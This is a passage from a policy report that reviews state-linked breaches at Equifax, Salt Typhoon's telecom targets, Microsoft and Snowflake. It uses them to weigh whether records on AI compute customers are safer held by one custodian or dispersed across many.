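Equifax told GAO that another cause was poor segmentation, as its databases were not separated from one another. Better segmentation might have limited the intruders to the three databases behind the portal instead of 51. A single custodian can segment its own records to get some of the protection that people hope to get from using many custodians.

### What the thieves took

Equifax's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing to the US securities regulator, gives the approximate number of Americans affected for each type of record.

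| Type of record | Americans affected |
| --- | --- |
| Names and birth dates | 146.6 million |
| Social Security numbers | 145.5 million |
| Home addresses | 99 million |
| Phone numbers | 20.3 million |
| Numbers of driver's licences | 17.6 million |
| Email addresses | 1.8 million |
| Payment cards, with expiry dates | 209,000 |
| Documents uploaded to the dispute portal | 182,000 |

Published totals of the people affected vary because Equifax kept finding more. It announced 143 million in September 2017, soon raised this to 145.5 million, and in March 2018 added 2.4 million whose names and partial driver's licence numbers the thieves had taken. That seems to be how the House committee arrived at 148 million, or 56 percent of American adults. The uploaded documents included images of about 38,000 driver's licences, 3,200 passports and some military identity cards.

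The thieves also took data on nearly a million people in Britain and Canada. Equifax's Canadian branch counted about 8,000 affected Canadians, plus 11,670 card numbers that might have been affected, so almost all the rest must have been British. Tech Monitor's *Equifax Security Failures* gives a figure of 15.2 million for Britain, but that is the number of records, and one person can have many.

According to Equifax, its forensic experts found no evidence that the intruders had reached the core databases of consumer credit, employment and income, or commercial credit. Equifax had an interest in that finding, but it is fairly credible because an outside firm, Mandiant, investigated and the logs had survived. If it's right, the thieves could look up where someone lived and when they were born but usually not what they owed. The main exception is the people who had uploaded documents, about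 one in 800 of the victims, because anyone who contests a debt has to provide evidence about it.

### The charges against four members of China's military

The Justice Department announced the charges on 10 February 2020. Its indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), identifies Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei as members of the 54th Research Institute, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* lists the nine counts as three of conspiracy, two of unauthorised access and intentional damage to computers, one of economic espionage and three of wire fraud.

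Prosecutors allege that the group hid its activity by routing traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and setting at least one of them to wipe its logs every day. But it carelessly sent most of the 9,000 queries from two internet addresses in China that connected directly to Equifax.

A Chinese address proves little by itself, because a hacker from anywhere can rent or hijack a server in China. But the U.S. Department of Justice also alleges who used particular servers and when. For example, it alleges that Wang ran commands on an Equifax database between 20 and 22 July, and that Liu connected through a server in Singapore on 30 July, the day Equifax shut the portal. Equifax's logs could hardly have supplied the names, so investigators must have had another source, which they have not disclosed. If the details are accurate, the attribution is considerably stronger than any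 the government has published for the OPM breach.

The indictment includes a charge of economic espionage, which under American law means stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that Equifax's compiled personal data and its database schemas, which define how the data is organized, were trade secrets. They named China and the PLA in the indictment as the beneficiaries.

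The trade-secret charge probably helped prosecutors bring a case about something that officials also regarded as an intelligence operation. It does not show that the thieves wanted to copy Equifax's business. William Barr, then attorney general, said when announcing the case that the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for traditional spying abroad, but that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data justified an exception (Barr, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*).

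China denied the accusation. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China's government and military had never engaged in cyber theft of trade secrets, according to China Daily's *China refutes US accusation of cyber theft* (2020). Read literally, his statement does not rule out stealing personal data for intelligence purposes, but Geng may have been answering the charge in the prosecutors' terms.

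No court has tested the evidence. Digital Trends reported that David Bowdich, the FBI's deputy director, acknowledged that the bureau could not take the four into custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and none of the four seems to have faced trial since.

### Was the motive intelligence?

Before the indictment, the best evidence for an intelligence motive was that nobody could find the data. In February 2019 CNBC reported on interviews with eight experts, including people who search criminal markets for stolen data and intelligence officials who had worked on the investigation. None knew where the data was, and it had never appeared on underground markets, according to MacDailyNews' *The great Equifax mystery* (2019), which quotes the report. Soon after the breach, some people had claimed to be selling it. Fortune's *Equifax Whodunnit* (2017) noted that it was unclear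 whether their data was authentic, and none of the offers seems to have proved genuine.

WTSP, a Florida television station, summarised two theories from CNBC's report. One was that a foreign government was using the data to identify and recruit spies. The other, which some people with law-enforcement backgrounds favoured, was that criminals had found the data "too hot" to sell. The criminal theory was reasonable in 2017, when investigators across the country were looking for the data, but it becomes less convincing each year. Still, a cautious criminal could have sold the records in small batches, and a buyer would have trouble telling a Social Security number stolen from Equifax from the same number stolen elsewhere. The lack of a known sale is therefore decent evidence against ordinary fraud but doesn't exclude it. Gizmodo raised another possibility, that the hackers had quietly sold everything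 to an intelligence agency.

The indictment is stronger evidence, if the prosecutors have named the right people, because a military research institute has little reason to steal 145 million identities for credit-card fraud. The PLA might still have wanted the data for several reasons. Barr mentioned "intelligence targeting packages", meaning files on people whom a spy service might recruit or watch, but he also said that such data had economic value and could help China develop AI. The theft was probably state espionage, but nobody has shown publicly what the data was for.

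### What the Anthem and Marriott thefts add

Barr grouped Equifax with three other thefts that he attributed to China, from OPM, Anthem and Marriott.

Anthem, a health insurer, announced in February 2015 that hackers had taken records on nearly 79 million people. The records contained names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses and employment details, including some income data. Anthem found no sign that the hackers had taken diagnoses or claims. In 2019 prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group based in China but did not allege that the group worked for the Chinese government.

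Marriott announced in November 2018 that intruders had had access since 2014 to the reservation system of Starwood, a hotel group it bought in 2016. It later estimated that they had reached up to 383 million guest records, including about 5 million unencrypted passport numbers. The records also included arrival and departure dates, so they showed where and when people had travelled.

An intelligence service could gain a lot by linking these collections. Suppose it wants a source inside an American submarine programme. It can use stolen clearance files to list 4,000 people who work there, but that is far too many to approach, and most would report the contact to their employer. Credit files show that 200 of them have fallen behind on their debts. Hotel records show that six of those 200, few enough to study one by one, stay in Bangkok every spring. The service can arrange a seemingly chance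 meeting there more safely than in Virginia.

The credit files alone would have yielded millions of Americans with debts, few of whom know anything about submarines, and the hotel records alone would have yielded many tourists. The estimate of six names also depends on debt and travel being unrelated. People who are short of money may travel less, in which case the list would have three or four names, which would still give the service candidates.

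The data actually stolen would not work quite as well as in the example, because the Equifax intruders apparently did not get the credit files. Clearance forms cover finances, but a form from 2013 won't show a debt from 2016. Anthem's data shows income, but a well-paid engineer can still be short of money. So the financial step in the example would have depended on old information, except for the few people whose dispute documents the thieves had.

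Equifax's data would mostly have helped a thief match records from different collections. A hotel record typically has a guest's name and home address but no Social Security number. A thief with Equifax's table could look up the guest by name and address, find the number, and use it to search other collections. This would have added little for people with clearances, since OPM's files already had their addresses, though Equifax's may have been more recent. It would have been more useful for people OPM never investigated, such as an applicant's friends or executives at a private technology company.

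No public evidence shows that anyone combined the four collections. Barr said only that such thefts "can feed" the creation of targeting packages. The officials who told reporters that China was cross-referencing stolen data were mostly describing events before the Equifax breach, so their accounts don't show what happened to Equifax's records. The thefts were not all attributed to the same organisation, either. Prosecutors blamed the army for the Equifax breach, while American officials told reporters that hackers working for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, had stolen Marriott's records. Spy agencies in the same country do not always share data. Still, matching records by computer takes little effort, and a government that had all four collections would have had an obvious reason to try, so it probably did.

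These thefts weaken the case for partitioning, whoever holds the data now. An insurer, a hotel group, a credit bureau and a government agency each held different information, and intruders got into all four within about four years. A government that has the resources to keep trying may eventually collect all of it.

### Who pays when a bureau loses its files

Equifax earns most of its income from lenders and other businesses, and the people in its files cannot leave if it fails to protect their data. Demos argued that credit bureaus therefore have too little at stake in protecting consumers' information. U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, made a similar argument to Congress, calling for financial penalties and strong oversight because people had never given the bureaus permission to collect their data.

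Federal oversight of the credit bureaus' data security was thin in 2017. According to GAO, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a credit bureau for poor security but had no power to examine one in advance, so it typically acted only after an incident. The Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection examined the larger credit bureaus, but its recent examinations had focused on matters such as the accuracy of credit reports, and it had no authority over the main federal rule on safeguarding their data.

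The breach did cost Equifax a lot. In 2019 it settled with federal regulators, states and consumers for at least $650 million, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Indicts Four Chinese Army Spies For Equifax Hack*. The FTC put the amount at no less than $575 million and possibly up to $700 million, or about $4 to $5 for each of the 147 million people affected. Richard Smith, the chief executive, lost his job, and the share price fell by about a third in little more than a week.

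Equifax's clients mostly stayed. The IRS ended one of its contracts, according to GAO, but the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service kept theirs, with changes to terms such as how Equifax must notify them of future breaches. The company's revenue was about $3.4 billion in 2017 and rose slightly in 2018. Revenue would surely have fallen if the people in the files had been able to leave.

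After the breach, Equifax's new chief executive, Mark Begor, told shareholders in the *2018 Annual Report* that the company had begun the year with a renewed focus on data security. Equifax planned to spend about $1.25 billion on technology and security from 2018 to 2020, and in its settlement with consumers it promised at least $1 billion over five years. These sums overlap, and they include new computer systems that Equifax might have bought anyway, so they overstate what it spent purely on protection. Even so, Equifax was probably spending too little on security before the breach, given how much it committed afterwards.

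It is unclear from the breach alone how much of that neglect arose because consumers could not take their data elsewhere. Experian and TransUnion had the same incentives and are not known to have lost American files on a similar scale. Marriott's guests could have booked elsewhere, yet intruders spent four years in the Starwood system. Bad management of an old, sprawling network explains much of what happened at Equifax, and a company with more to lose from angry consumers might have been just as slow to find an expired certificate.

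The incentive problem is clearer for espionage than for fraud. A fraud victim can prove a loss with a bank statement, and the settlement set aside money for such claims. Someone a foreign service has secretly put on a list of six possible recruits has no loss to prove and will usually never find out. The government suffers much of the harm when a spy is recruited this way, and it cannot easily trace that harm to one custodian's breach. Fines and lawsuits based on provable losses will therefore give any custodian, including a compute-vetting intermediary, less reason to guard against espionage than against fraud.

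## The Salt Typhoon intrusions: wiretap and call records held by many telephone companies

American telephone companies have never pooled their call records. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and hundreds of smaller firms each keep their own. In 2024 US officials found that hackers working for China had broken into several of these companies, and by the end of December they had counted nine. The hackers copied call records, some calls and texts, and information connected with court-ordered wiretaps. Keeping the records separate did not stop them from stealing data from AT&T and Verizon, two of the three largest companies. T-Mobile, the third, says it lost no customer data. Dispersal may therefore have kept some records safe, though T-Mobile's own defences probably mattered more.

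### What telephone companies hold

A telephone company needs to know who called whom to run its network and bill its customers. Its call records list the two numbers, the time and length of each call, and often the cell tower a mobile phone used. They don't include what anybody said, but a foreign intelligence service could still use a year of a senator's call records to identify the senator's doctor, donors and closest advisers. The calls and texts also pass through the company's equipment, and someone who controls that equipment can copy any that aren't encrypted.

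Each company also has a wiretap system, because the law requires one. Police could once tap a phone by attaching a recorder to a copper line. This became harder as networks went digital and mobile, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It requires companies to build their networks so that they can carry out lawful wiretaps, and many other countries have similar laws, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). The duty falls on every company because only the one that runs a network can pick out a single customer's traffic. Typically, an investigator brings a court order for a phone number, and the company's staff enter the number in the wiretap system, known as a lawful intercept system. The system then sends investigators a copy of the calls, or just a list of the numbers dialled.

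These records are mostly partitioned by company. AT&T holds its customers' call records and the wiretap orders that concern them, and Verizon holds the same for its own customers. But a call from an AT&T customer to a Verizon customer leaves a record at both companies, so an intruder who steals only AT&T's records also learns something about Verizon's customers.

### What the hackers took

Microsoft gives names ending in "Typhoon" to hacking groups that it believes work for the Chinese state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). Other security firms use their own names, and their groupings don't match exactly. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned a Chinese cybersecurity company for its alleged part in the Salt Typhoon hacks.

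The fullest official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, and signed by agencies from 12 other countries. The agencies linked the activity to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. They did not publish the evidence for this link, and China has denied involvement. The accusation is still much firmer than any the United States made publicly over OPM.

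In November 2024, FBI and CISA said the hackers had taken three kinds of information from "multiple" companies.

| Information | How the companies divide it | What the hackers got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call records | Each company has its own customers' calls | Customer records from several companies; no official total |
| Calls and texts | Each company carries its own customers' | Those of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics |
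| Information under court-ordered requests | Each company has the orders for its own customers | "Certain information", which officials have not described further |

The hackers targeted the phone conversations of politicians including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice-president. Verizon said the hackers had compromised a "small percentage" of its customers' call records, according to CRN's *Verizon Says It Has 'Contained The Cyber Incident'*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said the hackers gained access to the location and phone data of millions of Americans (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers from AT&T and Verizon on Chinese "Salt Typhoon" Hack*). These statements could both be true, because AT&T and Verizon together serve about 265 million people, and even 1 percent of that would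 be 2.65 million.

Counts of the victims differ because they measure different things. In December 2024 the White House counted nine American telecom companies as victims, which is best read as a minimum, since nobody has published a full list. In August 2025 the FBI said that it had notified at least 600 organisations and that the campaign had reached some 80 countries. Defense One reports that the FBI told these organisations only that the hackers were interested in their systems, so many of them may have lost nothing.

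It's also unclear how long the hackers stayed. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said the intrusions had been going on since at least 2019, while the advisory that the FBI helped write gives 2021. Either way, the campaign was years old when officials discovered it, though the hackers may have spent much less time in any one company. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, said the United States would probably never learn the full extent of the intrusions. She told reporters at a briefing covered by Cybersecurity Dive that the hackers had erased logs and that many companies hadn't kept adequate ones.

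### How the same methods worked at company after company

The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic across a network. Telephone companies buy routers from a few manufacturers, so a method of breaking into one company's routers often works on another's. Cisco made most of the routers from which the hackers collected traffic.

NSA, CISA and FBI describe the techniques in detail. On a typical Cisco router, an attack could go like this:

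1. The hackers find a router whose web-based control page is open to the internet.
2. They use one known flaw to create an administrator's account without a password, and another to take complete control.
3. They add their own address to the router's list of permitted addresses, so that they can come back.
4. They record the traffic in which the company's engineers log in to other machines, extract passwords from it, and use these to get into more routers.
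5. They set the routers to copy traffic of interest and send the copies out through a tunnel, a channel that blends in with the ordinary traffic between networks.

As of August 2025, the agencies had not seen the hackers use any flaw that the manufacturer didn't already know about. One of the Cisco flaws on their list dates from 2018. According to Defense One, patches existed, but many telecom companies never installed them. The hackers also guessed weak logins, such as "cisco" for both the username and the password. Many companies had neglected the same few patches for years, whereas Equifax missed one patch on one website. The telecom intrusions were therefore a common-cause failure, in which one weakness exposes many custodians at once.

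The companies' networks also connect directly to one another, because a call from a Verizon phone has to reach an AT&T phone. The hackers used these links to move from one company to the next, and sometimes broke into an organisation only to reach another. A small, careless company could therefore endanger larger ones, so adding custodians can give hackers more ways in. Cloud companies have less need to trust each other's equipment, so this risk may be smaller for them.

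In early 2024 the hackers also stole router configuration files belonging to other government bodies and infrastructure companies, including at least two state government agencies. These files can contain passwords and a map of the network, much like the manuals that intruders took from OPM before the larger theft.

The hackers had to break into each company separately and learn its network, but they could reuse their tools and knowledge. Suppose the first company takes a team 200 working days, mostly spent learning how such networks fit together, and each of the next eight takes 50. All nine then take 600 days, whereas nine unfamiliar companies would have taken 1,800. Nobody outside China knows the real figures, but the agencies report that the hackers often attacked large numbers of vulnerable devices at the same time, which suggests that each additional company took fairly little extra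 work.

The agencies still don't know how the hackers first got into most of the companies, which they call a "critical information gap". In the cases investigators could reconstruct, the hackers exploited known flaws, but they may have used more sophisticated methods in the other cases.

### Which companies say the hackers are gone

AT&T and Verizon announced at the end of December 2024 that their networks were clear. AT&T said it detected no activity by state hackers, and Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this. A few days earlier, federal officials had declined to say that the hackers were out of any company's network.

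Both companies had hired Mandiant, the firm that also investigated the Equifax breach, to assess their security. Neither will give the assessments to Congress. Mandiant did not provide them either when Cantwell asked it directly, apparently on the companies' instructions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Mandiant and AT&T declined to comment to Nextgov/FCW for *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). A list of a network's weaknesses would help the next hacker, so it is reasonable to keep the assessments from the public, but that is a poor reason for refusing to show them to senators in private. Until somebody outside the companies has read the assessments, the claims deserve only moderate trust.

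T-Mobile has explained much more. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (2024), its security chief, Jeff Simon, wrote that intruders had come in from the network of a fixed-line provider, and that T-Mobile had cut the connection before they reached customer data. He told Cybersecurity Dive that his staff caught them within days. The intruders had tried to get into less than 1 percent of T-Mobile's routers and had used no software flaw. They posed as a trusted router at the edge of the network, according to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon mientras los intentos de intrusión* (2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Simon and three colleagues cut the connection by severing a cable at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington.

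This account also calls for caution because it makes T-Mobile look good and, as TeleSemana points out, the company has not released enough technical detail for anyone to check it. In 2024 Simon could not say whether the intruders were Salt Typhoon, although T-Mobile now treats the episode as theirs. But he also said that outside specialists had gone through detailed logs from the period, which most of the other victims could not have given them.

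Simon gave several reasons why T-Mobile did better. It operates only in the United States, has almost no fixed-line network, and runs newer 5G equipment where competitors still rely on 4G. It had divided its network into layers, so an intruder on an outer router could not reach the rest directly. Its staff log in without relying on a password they could give away. Some of these are good security practices, while others only make T-Mobile different from its competitors. An intrusion method that works on eight similar networks may fail on a ninth built differently, so dispersal protects records better when the custodians have little in common.

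Before that, T-Mobile had acknowledged eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, including one in 2021 that exposed personal data on more than 76 million people. A company that holds off a foreign intelligence service may already have lost the same customers' identity records in an earlier breach.

### Whether having many victims helped

The Salt Typhoon campaign ran for at least three years before it came to light, even though any one of the many targeted companies could have exposed it by noticing. The FBI seems to have noticed before most of the victims did. In their first joint statement, in October 2024, the FBI and CISA said the FBI had identified the activity and then notified the companies.

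After that, having several victims helped somewhat, because investigators could pass what they learned at one company to others, which is impossible with only one custodian. Such warnings led T-Mobile to start looking for Salt Typhoon's known techniques in the summer of 2024. The search found nothing, and T-Mobile caught the intruders later through routine monitoring, so the warnings may have mattered less than they seem to. T-Mobile then told the government and other companies about the technique it had seen.

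Removing the hackers was probably harder because there were so many victims. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that when one company responds to a break-in, the hackers may hide better in other networks they have entered. The hackers also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to watch for signs that anyone had noticed them. Ideally, every company would therefore remove them at the same time. OPM failed to do this even within a single agency, evicting one intruder but missing another. Doing it across nine competing companies, some of which lack logs, is much harder. In February 2026, more than a year after AT&T and Verizon declared their networks clear, Cantwell cited reports that the hackers were probably still inside American telecom networks.

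### What a wiretap system tells a spy

A list of tapped phone numbers is very useful to the people on it. Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer in Chicago runs five informants, of whom two use AT&T, two use Verizon and one uses T-Mobile, and the FBI has tapped one of the AT&T phones. If the officer's colleagues have stolen the lists from AT&T and Verizon, the officer can drop that informant or use the tapped phone to feed the FBI false information. The officer also learns that the other three AT&T and Verizon customers are not on either list and can rely on them more, but still doesn't know whether the T-Mobile customer's phone is tapped. Partitioning the records hides the status of only one informant in five, because the stolen lists come from the companies with most of the customers.

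China probably learned something of this kind, though officials have not confirmed it. Defense One reports that the hackers breached several companies' lawful intercept systems, which store wiretap requests. In October 2024 the Congressional Research Service, as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, assessed that the group appeared to have conducted counterintelligence operations, meaning efforts to find out what other countries' spy-catchers know. But officials described the stolen information as "subject to" court-ordered requests, which could mean the numbers under surveillance or the records that companies had gathered in response. No official has publicly identified a Chinese agent who escaped because of the theft.

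Congress had good reasons for requiring these systems, and judges approve the wiretaps. But each government request is itself secret, and the 1994 law leaves a copy with every company that receives one. Checks on compute customers could have the same effect. If a regulator asks a cloud company about a particular developer, anyone who can read the company's compliance files will know that the developer is under suspicion.

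The 1994 wiretap law was responsible for only part of the theft. The hackers controlled routers that carried everybody's traffic, and could copy calls and texts there without using a wiretap system. Companies would also have kept call records for billing anyway. Without the law, China would probably still have learned whom American politicians were phoning, but it could not have taken from the companies a ready-made list of whom the government was watching. The wiretap systems therefore account for a small part of the theft by volume, but possibly the part that most damaged the FBI.

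### Security rules, and the breach of the FBI's own system

The break-ins briefly led to stricter rules. In December 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, proposed to rule that the 1994 wiretap law already required them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that the companies write cybersecurity plans and certify every year that they were following those plans, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The commission adopted the ruling in January 2025, just before Trump took office. In November 2025 its new Republican majority rescinded the rules in a party-line vote, arguing that the ruling had misread the law and that companies were already making improvements voluntarily. A month later, a former head of the FCC's security bureau told the Senate that he doubted companies would do enough without strong verification.

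The government knew about weaknesses in the phone system by June 2022, when CISA received a report it had commissioned. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks, and CISA kept it from the public for four years, as the Bloomberg reporter Ryan Gallagher describes in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who had long pressed for its release, says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system that phone companies use to route calls between networks, but two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in that way. Wyden's claim is therefore optimistic, since mandatory standards would have helped only if they had also made companies install patches and Congress had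 passed them quickly.

In August 2026 a House investigation found that three state-owned Chinese telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite years of government restrictions, according to David DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This shows how the traffic could travel, but not that the firm knew what it was carrying.

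The most serious recent breach was at the FBI. On 17 February 2026 it noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network, which it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The FBI told Congress that the system was unclassified but held the results of surveillance, including data from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials (Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the 'Sophisticated' Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026)). The system also held personal details of people under investigation. By April the FBI had classed the breach as a "major incident" (Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026)).

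TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* (2026) describes the hackers as linked to China, but the FBI does not appear to have publicly accused anyone, and nothing released so far links the breach to Salt Typhoon. The security company Malwarebytes suggested in *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain* (2026) that the hackers may have got in through a supplier.

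If China was responsible, it has reached American wiretap information through both the telephone companies and the FBI. Each telephone company had part of the information, but the FBI had to gather the results of its own surveillance in one place to use them, so there was always a pool to steal from. For compute, the licence applications at BIS are a similar pool.

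## The Microsoft and Snowflake breaches: separate customers on a shared cloud

Without an intermediary, the files on AI developers stay with the cloud companies that rent them chips, and two breaches suggest how thieves might steal them. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a key stolen from Microsoft to read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. In 2024 criminals used passwords stolen from many customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses, to get into those customers' accounts. The Microsoft breach is the better guide to the risk to compute records, because a cloud provider keeps its files on customers in its own systems, where the customers can't protect them. The records are also less dispersed than one might expect from the number of cloud companies, since three of them receive about 61 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure.

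### How one key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations

When an employee logs in to a cloud email service, the login system checks the password and any second factor. It then issues a token, a short digital pass that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret number called a signing key. The mail server checks the signature to confirm that the token was made with the key, then opens the mailbox without requiring the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make a token for any user. Changing passwords or requiring smart cards doesn't stop the thief, who never goes through the login page.

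Microsoft calls the group behind the 2023 intrusion Storm-0558. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's login system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail. Organisations' accounts have a separate login system with its own keys, so the stolen key should not have worked on them. But customers had asked Microsoft for a single list of valid keys covering both systems. Microsoft provided one but did not properly update the code meant to tell the two kinds of key apart, so a token signed with a key for personal accounts could open a mailbox at the State Department.

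With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Starting in May 2023, it read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Nothing in Microsoft's systems would have stopped the hackers from reaching more organisations, but Microsoft believes they limited themselves to avoid detection.

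The victims included Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Raimondo's department runs the export controls on AI chips, so the thieves may have read something about those controls, which checks on compute customers would support.

The evidence that China was responsible is fairly strong. Microsoft, the FBI and CISA all judged that the hackers behaved like a state espionage group, and Google connected them to the people who broke into its own network in 2009. The choice of victims also fits, since some of the first compromised State Department accounts that investigators found belonged to staff preparing Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. China denied involvement.

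### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft in mid-June, about a month after the hackers got in. It did so through an alert that its security staff had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert used a log of which programs opened items in each mailbox, and it flagged programs that didn't normally do so.

This log came with a more expensive licence, which the State Department had bought but few if any of the other victims had. CISA later worked out that the hackers couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the log, so any victim that had it could in principle have caught them. But few organisations studied it closely, and a small one would have struggled to.

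The Commerce Department learned of the theft from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first said the hackers got in on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Commerce couldn't investigate the earlier period properly because Microsoft had not kept the detailed log for customers who weren't paying for it. After the breach, Microsoft agreed to include the log in cheaper licences.

Warning the victims also went badly. Some told the FBI that they had taken Microsoft's notifications for spam. Don Bacon, a congressman whose personal email the hackers had read, thought Microsoft's message about changing his password looked fraudulent.

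### What the review board concluded about Microsoft

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It still replaced keys for personal accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process caused a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack, which suggests the problem lay more with Microsoft than with cloud companies in general. But the board learned about the other providers mainly by interviewing them, and it had not investigated a break-in at any of them.

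Microsoft has never established how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. Until then, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

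The board also described an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought the networking company Affirmed Networks and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to Microsoft's corporate network from a device that Storm-0558 had already compromised. Between April and August 2021 the hackers used this access to look for documents about Microsoft's login systems. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence of a link.

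### What Microsoft has changed

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign tokens without releasing the key. The keys now change automatically. In *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft said it was also moving the signing service to better-isolated machines, and linked these changes to the methods it suspected Storm-0558 of using.

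Hardware protection should work well against attackers who copy a key from a file or a computer's memory. It protects much less against mistakes in how services check tokens, which also enabled the 2023 breach. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported such a mistake in Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations. An attacker could have used it to act as an administrator for almost any customer. Microsoft fixed it within days and said it had found no sign of abuse.

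Microsoft's wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), is unfinished. In April 2025, Microsoft rated five of the programme's 28 objectives as near completion and 11 as having made significant progress, according to SecurityWeek. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report*, three had reached their target, three were near completion and 12 had made significant progress. That looks slow for 15 months, but the two counts may not be comparable because Microsoft sometimes changes the objectives. Protecting signing keys was still at "significant progress" in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

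According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), login methods that resist phishing now cover 99.97 percent of the company's pairings of users and devices. But a patient attacker needs only one exposed pairing, and if there are a million pairings, 300 are still exposed.

These are Microsoft's own measurements. Robert Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with significant effort to replace outdated systems, and his view deserves some weight because he sat on the board that criticised it. The same members are unlikely to revisit the subject as a board, because the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025.

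### Attacks on large clouds since then

No state theft on the scale of Storm-0558's through a large cloud company's own login system seems to have come to light in 2025 or 2026. In July 2025 Chinese groups attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, but they hit servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's cloud version. This is weak evidence for leaving records with large providers, because a provider can miss such a theft, as Microsoft did in 2023 until a customer reported it.

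In the most worrying recent case, hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Reuters couldn't establish who the hackers were or whether they took anything, so a state may not have been behind the breach. It did not affect mission-critical or classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026).

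The Air Force built Cloud One on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports*). According to one of Reuters' sources, the hackers exploited a bug to get into the control plane, the software that administrators use to run all of Cloud One, which the source likened to holding a universal remote. If the source is right, using four cloud companies gave the Air Force little protection, because one control plane covered all four. A compute-vetting intermediary with standing access to many providers' customer records would be a similar single point of entry.

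### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake's customers use it to store and analyse large tables of data, such as sales records and customer lists. Each customer has its own account and can't see the data in anyone else's. In 2024, thieves stole data by logging in as the customers, so they didn't need to bypass the separation between accounts.

Mandiant traced the thefts to infostealers, malware that copies passwords from infected computers. Those computers did not belong to Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords were several years old, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*, but they still worked. The compromised accounts did not use multi-factor authentication, and Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems, according to teiss' *Cyberattacks on Snowflake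 customers more widespread than initially believed*. That conclusion suited Snowflake, which was working with Mandiant on the investigation, but it is believable because the stolen passwords are enough to explain the thefts.

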